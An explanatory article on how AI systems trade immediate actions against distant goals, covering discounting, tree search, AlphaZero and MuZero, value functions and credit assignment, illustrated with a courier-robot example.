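# How AI systems choose short-term actions in pursuit of long-term goals, and why this is treated as a mark of intelligence

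## What it means to choose now for the sake of later

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts one step at a time. A chess program makes a single move, a delivery robot turns its wheels for a fraction of a second, and a language model (a program trained to continue text) produces a fragment of a sentence or runs one command. People usually want results that come much later, such as a won game, a delivered parcel, or working software. The system therefore has to connect its current step with an outcome that may be hundreds of steps away, even though most of the steps in between bring no reward by themselves. Psychologists and computer scientists have long treated this ability as a mark of intelligence, at least since William James made the pursuit of future ends his criterion of mind in 1890.

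Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The *agent* is whatever chooses, and the *environment* is everything it acts on and gets information from. The environment's *state* is the set of facts that affect what can happen next. In chess, the state is roughly the position on the board and whose turn it is. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent chooses again. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that gives the agent's action in each situation. It can be as short as "stop if the light is red" or as long as the billions of numbers in a neural network.

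A *reward* is a number that scores a step. A *goal* is an outcome that a system's actions were selected to bring about, whether by a calculation, a training run or a designer's decision, and it need not be written down. A system's goal can differ from what its designers rewarded. For example, if they reward a robot for finding parcels but train it only in buildings where the parcels sit beside the lift, the robot may learn to head for lifts instead.

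### A courier in a corridor

Suppose a courier robot stands in a corridor. A job worth 2 is one step to its left, and a job worth 10 is four steps to its right. Doing either job ends the day, so the robot can do only one.

A *greedy choice* is the action that scores best on the next step. Stepping left scores 2 and stepping right scores 0, so a greedy courier robot goes left and ends its day with 2. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a system considers. The larger job is four steps away, so the robot still goes left with a horizon of three steps and goes right only if its horizon is at least four.

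A horizon cuts off the future at a fixed point. Reinforcement learning more often reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, using a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward on the first step counts in full, a reward on the second step is multiplied by γ, and a reward on the nth step is multiplied by γ to the power n−1.

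The left-hand job gives its reward on the first step, so it is worth 2 whatever the discount factor γ is. The right-hand job gives its reward on the fourth step, so it is worth 10 × γ³. With a factor of 0.9 it is worth 7.29 and the robot goes right, while with a factor of 0.5 it is worth 1.25 and the robot goes left. The robot's choice changes at a factor of about 0.585, where γ³ equals 0.2 and the two jobs are worth the same.

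The values change as the robot moves, because the distances do:

| Robot's position | Right job, factor 0.9 | Left job, factor 0.9 | Right job, factor 0.5 | Left job, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.29 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 step right | 8.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 steps right | 9 | 1.62 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 steps right | 10 | 1.46 | 10 | 0.25 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot goes right from every position. With 0.5, it goes left from the start, but if it were placed one step to the right, it would continue to the larger job. The two policies differ in only one of the four positions, the one where the robot starts. In the right-job columns, each entry is the one below it multiplied by the discount factor. The Bellman equation, covered in the section on value estimates, turns this pattern into a general method.

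Impatience is not the only reason to use a discount factor below 1. The factor can also account for the risk of never reaching a reward. If every step after the first carried a one-in-ten chance that the battery would die, the robot would reach the larger job with a probability of 72.9 per cent, and its expected reward would again be 7.29. Discounting also keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, and it gives the robot a reason not to delay. With a factor of exactly 1 and no limit on the length of the day, the robot could stand still for an hour before setting off and still get the same total.

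The drawback is that distant outcomes quickly lose value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the courier would choose the job worth 10 over the job worth 2 next door only if the larger job were at most sixteen steps away. The factor would have to exceed about 0.998 for the larger job to be the better choice at a thousand steps. Tasks of that length are common for a robot that acts several times a second.

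This arithmetic doesn't help a robot that has no information about what lies to its right. The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts, but working out which action leads to that reward requires a *world model*, which is whatever in a system predicts what will follow from an action. It could be a map, a physics simulator, or something less legible inside a neural network. *Look-ahead* means working out the consequences of possible actions before taking one. The predictions don't have to be certain. If the courier's model gives only some probability that the larger job is still open, and a wasted walk is worth nothing, then at a discount factor of 0.9 going right is still the better bet for any probability above about 27 per cent (2 divided by 7.29).

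### Reacting, correcting and predicting

A courier robot can reach the larger job in quite different ways. The crudest is to follow a fixed rule, "always step right". In this corridor, the robot earns the full 10 by following the rule, without predicting anything as it walks. Any foresight came from the programmer who wrote the rule or the training that produced it, and the rule fails if the jobs are swapped.

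Correcting errors by feedback is more robust. If the larger job has a radio beacon on it, the robot can measure its distance from the beacon and always move to reduce it. The robot will then get there even if somebody pushes it back two steps or moves the job further down the corridor. A thermostat works the same way, comparing the room's temperature with the setting on the dial and switching the heating according to the difference, without forecasting the weather. This method fails when the robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. If a wall stands between the robot and the beacon, and the way round begins with a few steps backwards, a robot that can only reduce the distance stays pressed against the wall.

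A robot that predicts the results of its actions can get around the wall. Before it moves, it compares pushing at the wall with taking the detour, and accepts being farther from its goal now so that it can be closer later. It can also compare the two jobs with each other, which the beacon-follower doesn't need to do because someone else chose its beacon.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, is the best-known early attempt to sort behaviour along these lines. They classified behaviour by what an outside observer can detect, namely the changes an object produces in its surroundings and how those changes relate to the events that act on it. They deliberately left out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, which let them put torpedoes and cats into one scheme. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*,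 Andrew Pickering of the University of Exeter traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour in successive steps. It first separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour counts as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with some other object or event, in time or in space. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this test. A roulette wheel does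 not, and neither does a clock, because its orderly movement heads for no particular final condition, even though its maker had a purpose in building it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. In this process, called negative feedback, how far an animal or machine is from its goal controls what it does next. A snake striking at a frog doesn't use feedback, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from its eyes through its nervous system to its muscles. Continuous feedback works better, especially when the goal moves, but it can also cause errors to grow. A machine that overshoots a moving light gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again on the other side, and swings wider each time until it misses the light. The researchers saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum,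 whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water towards their mouths. They proposed, based on this similarity, that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

The last split concerns prediction. An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to. A thermostat, which the essay doesn't mention, would belong in the same class. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. The authors called this first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. They suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction their nervous systems can manage.

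That hierarchy comes close to the idea of look-ahead, but it differs from the courier's problem in two ways. First, the paper treats prediction as a refinement of feedback, whereas a courier could work out "four steps right" at the outset and then walk with its sensors switched off, predicting without any correction. Second, the hierarchy covers how an object closes in on a goal it already has, as when a cat chases a single mouse, but not how it chooses between goals that differ in worth and distance. Rewards and discount factors handle that choice.

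### Whether this makes purpose too cheap

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the scheme was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that the 1943 essay defines "behavior" as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so even a perfectly static object exhibits behavior as long as other things are moving around it. He also objected that one can't identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo's run, for example, ends against a hull, but it also ends with a spent motor and a cloud of debris, and each of these is a final condition in a definite relation to other objects. An observer who names the hull as the goal is relying on knowledge of what navies want.

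In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections and still maintained that an observer should recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure or nature of the thing that acts. They widened the class of purposeful things to include some passive objects, such as a compass needle, and complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor's objection, their reply and his rejoinder all appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In the rejoinder, Taylor admitted the omission, denied that it weakened his criticisms, and set out his own account of purpose, which relied on belief and desire.

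Taylor seems to be right about the definition, since a test that a compass needle can pass does little to explain how a courier differs from a compass. But his alternative is hard to apply, because it is far from clear how anyone would establish that a machine has beliefs and desires. The 1943 approach was appealing because it needed only things an observer can see. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already found a position between the two in 1917 and 1918. He doubted that a thermostat's steady adjustment amounted to purpose. He looked instead for learning, where an animal tries one action after another and adopts the one that works, so that it makes sense to describe the action as a means.

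*Goal-directedness* is a similar idea. It is the extent to which a system's actions are selected because they bring about a particular outcome. The compass needle's swing was not selected for its result. Engineers selected the thermostat's switching for its result once, at the factory, while a courier that compares two jobs makes its own selection at every step. Goal-directedness does not depend on success, so a courier that sets off to collect a parcel is no less goal-directed if somebody has already taken it. The 1943 definition has trouble with that courier, because a wrong prediction steers it rather than signals from an object at the end of the corridor.

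To choose well over time, a system needs a way to rank outcomes, and any discount it applies for delay must leave distant outcomes with some weight. It also needs a way to connect its current action to those outcomes, either by using a world model to predict them before acting or by following a policy that has already learned the connection from earlier experience. Because some of its predictions will be wrong, it needs feedback from the environment as well.

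## Searching ahead before acting

A system with a world model can look ahead by *search*, which works in basically the same way in a chess program and a delivery robot. The system lists its available actions and predicts the state each one leads to. It repeats this from each predicted state to a chosen depth, producing a branching *tree* of possible futures. It then scores the end points and carries the scores back towards the present, keeping the best one wherever it would have a choice. It takes the first action in the best sequence but doesn't commit to the rest, because after one step it will have new information and can search again.

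Suppose the courier robot searches like this with a discount factor of 0.9, and scores any line of moves that ends without a job as 0. A tree three steps deep has five lines. In one, the robot steps left to the job worth 2. In another, it goes right, back, and then left, reaching the same job two steps later, when its discounted value is 1.62. The other three lines end before the robot has done any job, including the one where it goes right three times and stops one step short of the larger job. The robot therefore goes left, since 2 is the highest score.

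Searching a fourth step ahead brings the number of lines to eight, and one of them reaches the job worth 10. Discounted back to the start, that job is worth 7.29, so the robot goes right. The shallower tree already contained the first three steps of this line but had no useful score for the position they led to. If the robot had already had an estimate of 10 for that position, next to the larger job, three steps would have been enough. This is why learned value estimates, covered in the next section, are so important.

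### The cost of depth

If every state offers b actions, a tree d steps deep has b^d lines, where b is the *branching factor*. With two actions per state, twenty steps give about a million lines. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) estimates that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

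Some of this work is repeated. In the corridor, "right, left, right" and "right, right, left" end in the same place, and there are only six places, so a program that remembers its results can skip most of the tree. Chess programs also store positions they reach by more than one route, but chess has too many positions for this to be enough. Shannon estimated the number at roughly 10^43. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, or Japanese chess.

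When the task is to find a cheap route to a known goal, a program can save effort by exploring the most promising places first. The standard method is *A\** (pronounced "A star"). It keeps a list of the places it has reached but not yet explored from, and gives each a total:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps taken to reach a place, and h is an estimate of the steps remaining. A\* always continues from the place with the lowest total. Suppose one route has taken the courier 3 steps to a stairwell that is at least 5 steps from its parcel, and another has taken it 6 steps to a door that is at least 1 step from the parcel. The totals are 8 and 7, so A\* continues from the door. If the door is locked and the detour raises that route's total to 10, A\* goes back to the stairwell.

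As long as h never overestimates the remaining distance, the first complete route that A\* selects from its list is as short as any other. The beacon-following robot in the previous section used only the distance left, a measure like h, and got stuck against a wall. A\* can get around the wall because it keeps alternative routes on its list.

### Minimax and the horizon effect

A\* assumes that nobody is working against the program, but in chess an opponent makes half of the moves. Shannon handled this with *minimax*, which carries back the highest score at the program's turns and the lowest at the opponent's. In his illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best reply, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first, even if another would have turned out better against a poor reply.

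Because the program can't search to the end of the game, it needs an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores an unfinished position. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves. The king counted 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate would outweigh any other gain or loss.

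Shannon described two ways to use such a formula. A "type A" program examines every line to a fixed depth. Even a depth of three moves by each side would require about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation. A "type B" program examines only promising moves, and follows forcing sequences such as checks and captures further than quiet ones. Shannon favoured type B, partly because of experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had chess masters describe their analysis aloud. In one experiment, the master considered only 44 positions.

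According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* article, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A but still somewhat selective.

The most important of those algorithms is *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice. In Shannon's example, once the program knows that White's first move is worth +1, it can drop the second as soon as it finds the reply worth −7, because Black's other replies could only lower that move's value further. The program can skip more lines if it examines good moves early. With ideal ordering, the number of end points falls from about b^d to about b^(d/2), so a program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

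Still, a program has to stop searching somewhere, and it can misjudge the positions where it stops. Shannon noted that if the last move examined is White capturing a queen, White seems to be a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. He therefore wanted to apply the evaluation function only to quiet positions, and later chess programs search further through captures and checks for the same reason.

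The *horizon effect* is a version of this problem that is harder to fix, in which a program makes a delaying move that pushes a loss just beyond its search depth. Suppose the program is playing White, Black is about to capture White's trapped bishop, and the search is just deep enough to reach the capture. White can first advance a pawn, forcing Black to spend a move taking it. The bishop's capture now falls outside the search, so the program counts a loss of 1 point instead of 3 and gives up the pawn. It then loses the bishop anyway, for a total loss of 4. Searching deeper would expose this mistake, but the program could still make the same kind of mistake at the new depth limit.

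### Sampling the tree

*Monte Carlo tree search* doesn't try to cover every line to the same depth. It builds its tree unevenly through repeated trials, each with four steps:

1. Selection: the program moves down the tree it has built so far, favouring actions that have done well or that it has seldom tried.
2. Expansion: it adds a new state at the point where it leaves the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays on from there with quick, often random, actions until the task ends. This is called a *playout*.
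4. Backup: it adds the result to the averages of all the actions that it took on the way down.

After many trials, the program typically takes the first action that it has tried most often.

Playouts can provide information from far beyond the search tree. If the courier steps right and then wanders at random until it reaches a job, its discounted reward averages about 2.85, more than the 2 it gets for stepping left. Random playouts would therefore identify the better direction after a single step, while a three-step search that scores unfinished lines as 0 gets it wrong. But the playout estimate is noisy and far below the 7.29 that a purposeful walk would earn.

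The selection step has to balance good results against unfamiliar actions. One rule comes from MuZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind and described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Leaving out a term that barely matters in short searches, MuZero selects the action with the highest value of

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

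where Q is the action's average result so far on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the probability that a neural network gave it in advance, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that state. Suppose N is 100. An action with an average of 0.55, a prior probability of 0.5 and 60 tries gets about 0.65. One with an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.3 and only 4 tries gets 1.25, so the search tries the second action next. Its bonus shrinks with each further try, and it soon has to justify the attention with good results.

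### Replanning after every action

Engineers control physical machines in a similar way, using *receding-horizon control*, also called *model predictive control*. The controller works out the best sequence of actions over a fixed window, carries out the first one, measures what happened, and plans again with the window moved one step forward. If a gust of wind or a slipping wheel disturbs the machine, the controller can adjust at the next step instead of following the rest of an outdated plan.

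*Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) gives an idea of how often an agent needs to replan. In simulated mazes, the agent performed well, and almost equally well, whenever it replanned at least every 64 steps. Its performance dropped sharply when it committed to a full plan of 128 steps, and further at 256. This suggests that the agent needed to replan in these mazes, but not at every step.

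How long the window has to be depends on the task. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which deals with scheduling energy storage, defines a *forecast horizon* as a window so long that nothing beyond it could change the first decisions. For the courier, four steps are enough if no job is ever worth more than 10, because at a discount factor of 0.9, anything five or more steps away is worth at most 6.56, less than the 7.29 it already has in view. If there might be a job worth 1,000 at the far end of the building, four steps are not enough. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a related measure, the window length beyond which information about the future adds no profit, and notes that the only drawback of a longer window is more computing.

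Replanning can also cause failures by itself. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that planned five blocks of actions at a time and scored each plan only by its predicted distance from the goal at the end of the fifth block. When the goal was one block away, a plan that arrived immediately scored the same as one that arrived in the last block. The controller tended to choose late arrival, and because it replanned before reaching the fifth block, it kept postponing its arrival. It settled too far from the goal to count as a success, even when given four times as many steps. A new scoring rule that favoured earlier arrival reduced the fitted estimate of its settling distance from about 0.097 to about 0.039.

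### AlphaZero and MuZero

Shannon's evaluation function came from human chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learns its own evaluation function. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to explore and the estimate to score new positions, so it doesn't need playouts.

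AlphaZero starts with a random network and the rules of the game, and plays against itself, running 800 simulated lines for each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimated result is closer to how the game ended, and its move probabilities are closer to how often the search tried each move. Because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would on its own, learning from those choices improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one general design could be strong at chess, shogi and Go.

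AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that used alpha-beta search and a handcrafted evaluation function, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It searched about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its search was more selective, but it didn't necessarily use less computation, because it did far more computing per position and the two programs ran on very different hardware. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging the network's evaluations helped because errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax can carry the largest error back to the current move.

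AlphaZero needs the rules to predict what each move leads to. MuZero instead learns a model with three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as images of the board or screen, into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts the policy (which actions the search will favour) and the value (the total future reward). MuZero then searches through hidden states much as AlphaZero searches through board positions.

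The model therefore has to predict only rewards, policies and values. Nothing in the training requires a hidden state to look like a board or to contain enough information to reconstruct one. A courier built this way would have to predict that four steps right bring rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, but it could ignore the colour of the doors. MuZero still receives some of the rules, in the form of a list of legal moves in the current position, but it gets no such list for positions deeper in the tree.

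Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari video games, whose rules are much harder to write down. In Go, MuZero kept improving with more search time, up to ten seconds per move, compared with the tenth of a second used in training. In Atari, improvement levelled off at around 100 simulated lines per move, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

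### When a shorter horizon does better

Looking further ahead can't hurt an agent that has a perfect model and unlimited computing power. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that have to estimate their model from limited data. They distinguished the discount factor that the task sets for evaluating the agent's performance from the one the agent uses to plan. The agent can lower its planning discount factor, which shortens its effective horizon.

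One experiment used 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, the researchers drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. They built a model from each data set, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well the resulting policies did in the true problem. The best discount factor for planning was on average between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data.

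Their explanation is *overfitting*, which means treating accidents in a small sample as real patterns. With a discount factor of 0, only immediate rewards count, so the best policy is the same whatever the model predicts about later states. As the factor rises, more policies could be the best one under some model. For ten states and two actions, the number of such policies grows from 1 to at least 256, out of a possible 1,024. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses from a larger set using the same limited data, and is more likely to pick a policy that only looks good by chance.

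Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the rewards are known and non-negative:

loss ≤ R(γ′ − γ) / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here γ′ is the task's discount factor, γ the planner's, R the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, Π the number of policies that could be best, and n the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ equals γ′. The second is the loss from a poor model. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with the horizon, since 2/(1 − γ)² rises from 8 when γ is 0.5 to 20,000 when γ is 0.99. The formula explains the pattern but is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. Testing each candidate on held-back data came close to the best fixed factor at every data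 size.

The same pattern appeared with search depth in RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The researchers gave a Monte Carlo search an accurate model but limited the number of lines it could sample. An intermediate depth did best at each limit, and the best depth grew as the limit rose from 5,000 to 100,000 lines. A later paper by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, considers planning with an accurate model and identifies features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit how much a short horizon can reduce performance.

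Recent work with learned world models largely agrees, and adds detail about which errors matter. *HaM-World* (2026) tested different planning windows on four simulated control tasks. The best windows were 6 to 14 steps long. With a 20-step window, scores on three of the four tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than with the system's normal setting of 6. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) kept the model fixed and added noise to its predictions. Noise in details irrelevant to the decision was harmless at every depth, while noise in relevant details did more damage as the search went from one step to four. At four steps, the planner was scoring 256 end points, each with four steps of accumulated error.

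This makes it hard to judge a model by its average accuracy. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the model with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst of three at reaching distant goals. The three also differed in how much history they took in, so accuracy may not have been the cause.

### What search contributes to MuZero

MuZero searches both during training and when it plays afterwards, so its scores alone can't show where the search helps. To find out, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested different versions of MuZero on eight tasks. These included two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three simulated bodies that had to balance or move. They scaled the results so that an untrained policy scored 0 and the full system 100 per cent.

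| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the network better examples to learn from and took the agent to more informative situations. After training, searching before each move added little on most tasks, although it was important in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum.

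Search depth mattered less than one might expect. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the trees to two steps during training, agents still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. A learned value function scored the end points of those trees, so the search wasn't short-sighted like the three-step courier's. Giving trained agents much more search than usual, up to 625 simulated lines per move, lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points. The researchers thought that accumulating model errors might be responsible. They also warned that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so the results may understate what deep search can do on harder problems.

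Errors in the learned model were only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a search that expanded every action in turn, performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. They suggested that the value function was unreliable in situations that the trained policy would rarely enter. The policy steers Monte Carlo tree search away from most of those situations, but an exhaustive search includes them.

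*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that how end points are scored can matter even more than this. With the original scoring rule, a planner's success rate fell from 94 to 26 per cent when the goal was four times as far away. With a learned score that estimated how long the goal would take to reach, success was 98 per cent at both distances. In this case, the apparent limit on planning far ahead was due to a poor measure of progress. But the learned score did worse than a simpler measure based on position, with 34 per cent success against 70, when used with another version of the world model whose predictions drifted further from the score's training data.

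## Value estimates that stand in for the distant future

The three-step search sent the courier robot to the smaller job because it had no useful score for the cell next to the larger one. If every cell had a correct score, the robot would never need to look beyond its next step. For each possible step, it could add the reward to the discounted score of the cell the step leads to, then take the step with the highest total.

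A *value function* supplies these scores. For each state, it estimates the total reward the agent will collect from there, with later rewards discounted. That total depends on the agent's later actions, so a state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the courier's starting cell is worth 2 if the robot steps left and 7.29 if it walks to the larger job.

### The Bellman equation

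Under the best possible policy, correct values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and s′ is a state that might come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states, and maxₐ is the highest result across the available actions. Once the task has ended, the value is 0.

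Nothing in the corridor is random, so each action leads to only one possible next state. From the start, stepping left gives 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. The cell to the right is worth 8.1, so stepping right gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The robot goes right, and the start is worth 7.29. The robot chooses greedily, but it uses values instead of immediate rewards. Its choice is also the best in the long term, because the 8.1 includes everything the robot can gain after the first step.

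If the wheels slipped one time in five and left the robot where it was, the value V of the cell next to the larger job would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V. Solving for V gives about 9.76.

A program with a world model can work out the values before the robot moves. It sets them all to 0, then repeatedly applies the equation to every cell. The first pass gives 10 for the cell next to the larger job and 2 for the start. The second gives 9 for the next cell along, the third 8.1 for the one after that, and the fourth raises the start from 2 to 7.29. Each pass cuts the largest error to at most 0.9 times its previous size. The program needs as many passes as the search needed steps, but the robot can keep the results and use them from any cell.

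To use these values, the robot still has to know which cell each step leads to. It doesn't need to know this if it stores an *action value*, written Q(s, a), for each action in each state. At the start, Q is 2 for left and 7.29 for right, and the robot only has to pick the larger number.

### Learning values from experience

Without a world model, an agent can learn values by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, it compares its old estimate for the state it left with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for the state it reached. It then moves the old estimate part of the way:

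V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*.

Suppose all the courier's estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and somebody makes the robot walk right every day. On the first day, the first three steps change nothing, because each brings no reward and leads to a cell with an estimate of 0. The last step brings a reward of 10, so the estimate for the cell next to the job becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5. On the second day, the step into that cell raises the estimate for the cell before it to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. The last step then raises the 5 to 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 5) = 7.5.

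| | Start | 1 step right | 2 steps right | 3 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After day 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After day 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After day 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After day 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Correct value | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

After day 4, going right looks worth 0.9 × 2.53, or about 2.28, compared with 2 for going left. From then on, the robot would choose to go right, although its estimates are still far too low. If it had always taken the action that looked best, it would have gone left every day and never reached this point. Learning agents therefore have to *explore*, for example by sometimes acting at random. A courier that wandered entirely at random would reach the larger job before the smaller one on about one day in five.

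An agent could instead wait until the end of each day and average the final results for each state. The two methods can give different values. Suppose a robot has made eight trips through a loading bay, earning a reward of 1 on six and nothing on the other two, with no discounting. Only one of the eight trips began in the basement, and it earned nothing. Averaging final results gives the basement a value of 0. Temporal-difference learning, applied repeatedly to the same records, gives it 0.75, because the basement led to the loading bay, which has a value of 0.75. The second value is the better prediction as long as the robot's chance of a reward after reaching the loading bay doesn't depend on how it got there.

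### The credit-assignment problem

In the table, the reward took four days to affect the estimate for the start. If a task has a thousand steps and gives a reward only at the end, this simple method needs a thousand complete runs before the first step's estimate changes. Many systems therefore pass rewards back over several steps at once, but this also credits actions that had nothing to do with the reward.

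The *credit-assignment problem*, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. According to the survey, credit is hard to assign when results are delayed, when different sequences of actions can lead to the same place, and when many actions make little difference to the result. The survey also notes that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of credit. They usually use action values instead, but a high action value can simply mean that the agent was in a good position whatever it did.

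The problem has become pressing for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it and describes tasks in which a model takes 10 to more than 100 turns, such as running commands or opening web pages, and gets a single score at the end. In one software-engineering set-up, attempts averaged about 64 turns. Some common training methods apply the same correction to every action in an attempt, so if a wrong command on the third turn ruins the attempt, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty.

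Zhang also shows that even unlimited recorded data may not be enough to assign credit. Suppose an agent's action always matches some hidden condition, and the agent always succeeds. That record is equally consistent with a world where the action helps on average and one where it does harm. To tell them apart, an experimenter can restore the same situation, including its hidden parts, and try both actions.

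One response is to train a separate value function, or *critic*, to judge individual steps. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that a critic trained on final success gave language-model agents modest gains on five benchmarks, of up to 4.1 percentage points.

### How far a value function reaches

The discount factor limits how far into the future a value function can usefully extend. A common summary is the *effective horizon*:

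1 / (1 − γ)

The effective horizon is 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. It is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10 in total at a factor of 0.9. If discounting represents the risk that the task will end after each step, the effective horizon is also the average number of steps the task lasts.

Weight declines gradually across the effective horizon, whereas the depth of a search is a cut-off. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight and later steps carry the rest. This is why the courier would walk up to sixteen steps for the larger job. Some proposals for safer systems involve keeping the horizon short.

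### Values for many goals

The courier's values are useful for only one arrangement of jobs, so if tomorrow's parcel is in a different room, the robot has to learn new values. A *goal-conditioned value function*, written V(s, g), avoids this by taking the goal g as a second input. One neural network can then estimate how good a cell is for reaching the lift, the post room or the loading bay, and it may give reasonable estimates for goals it wasn't trained on.

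If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, these values measure distance. A goal four steps away is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, and one ten steps away is worth about 0.387. The robot gets closer by moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value for its current goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, discussed in the previous section, used a similar estimate of the time remaining to score the end points of a search.

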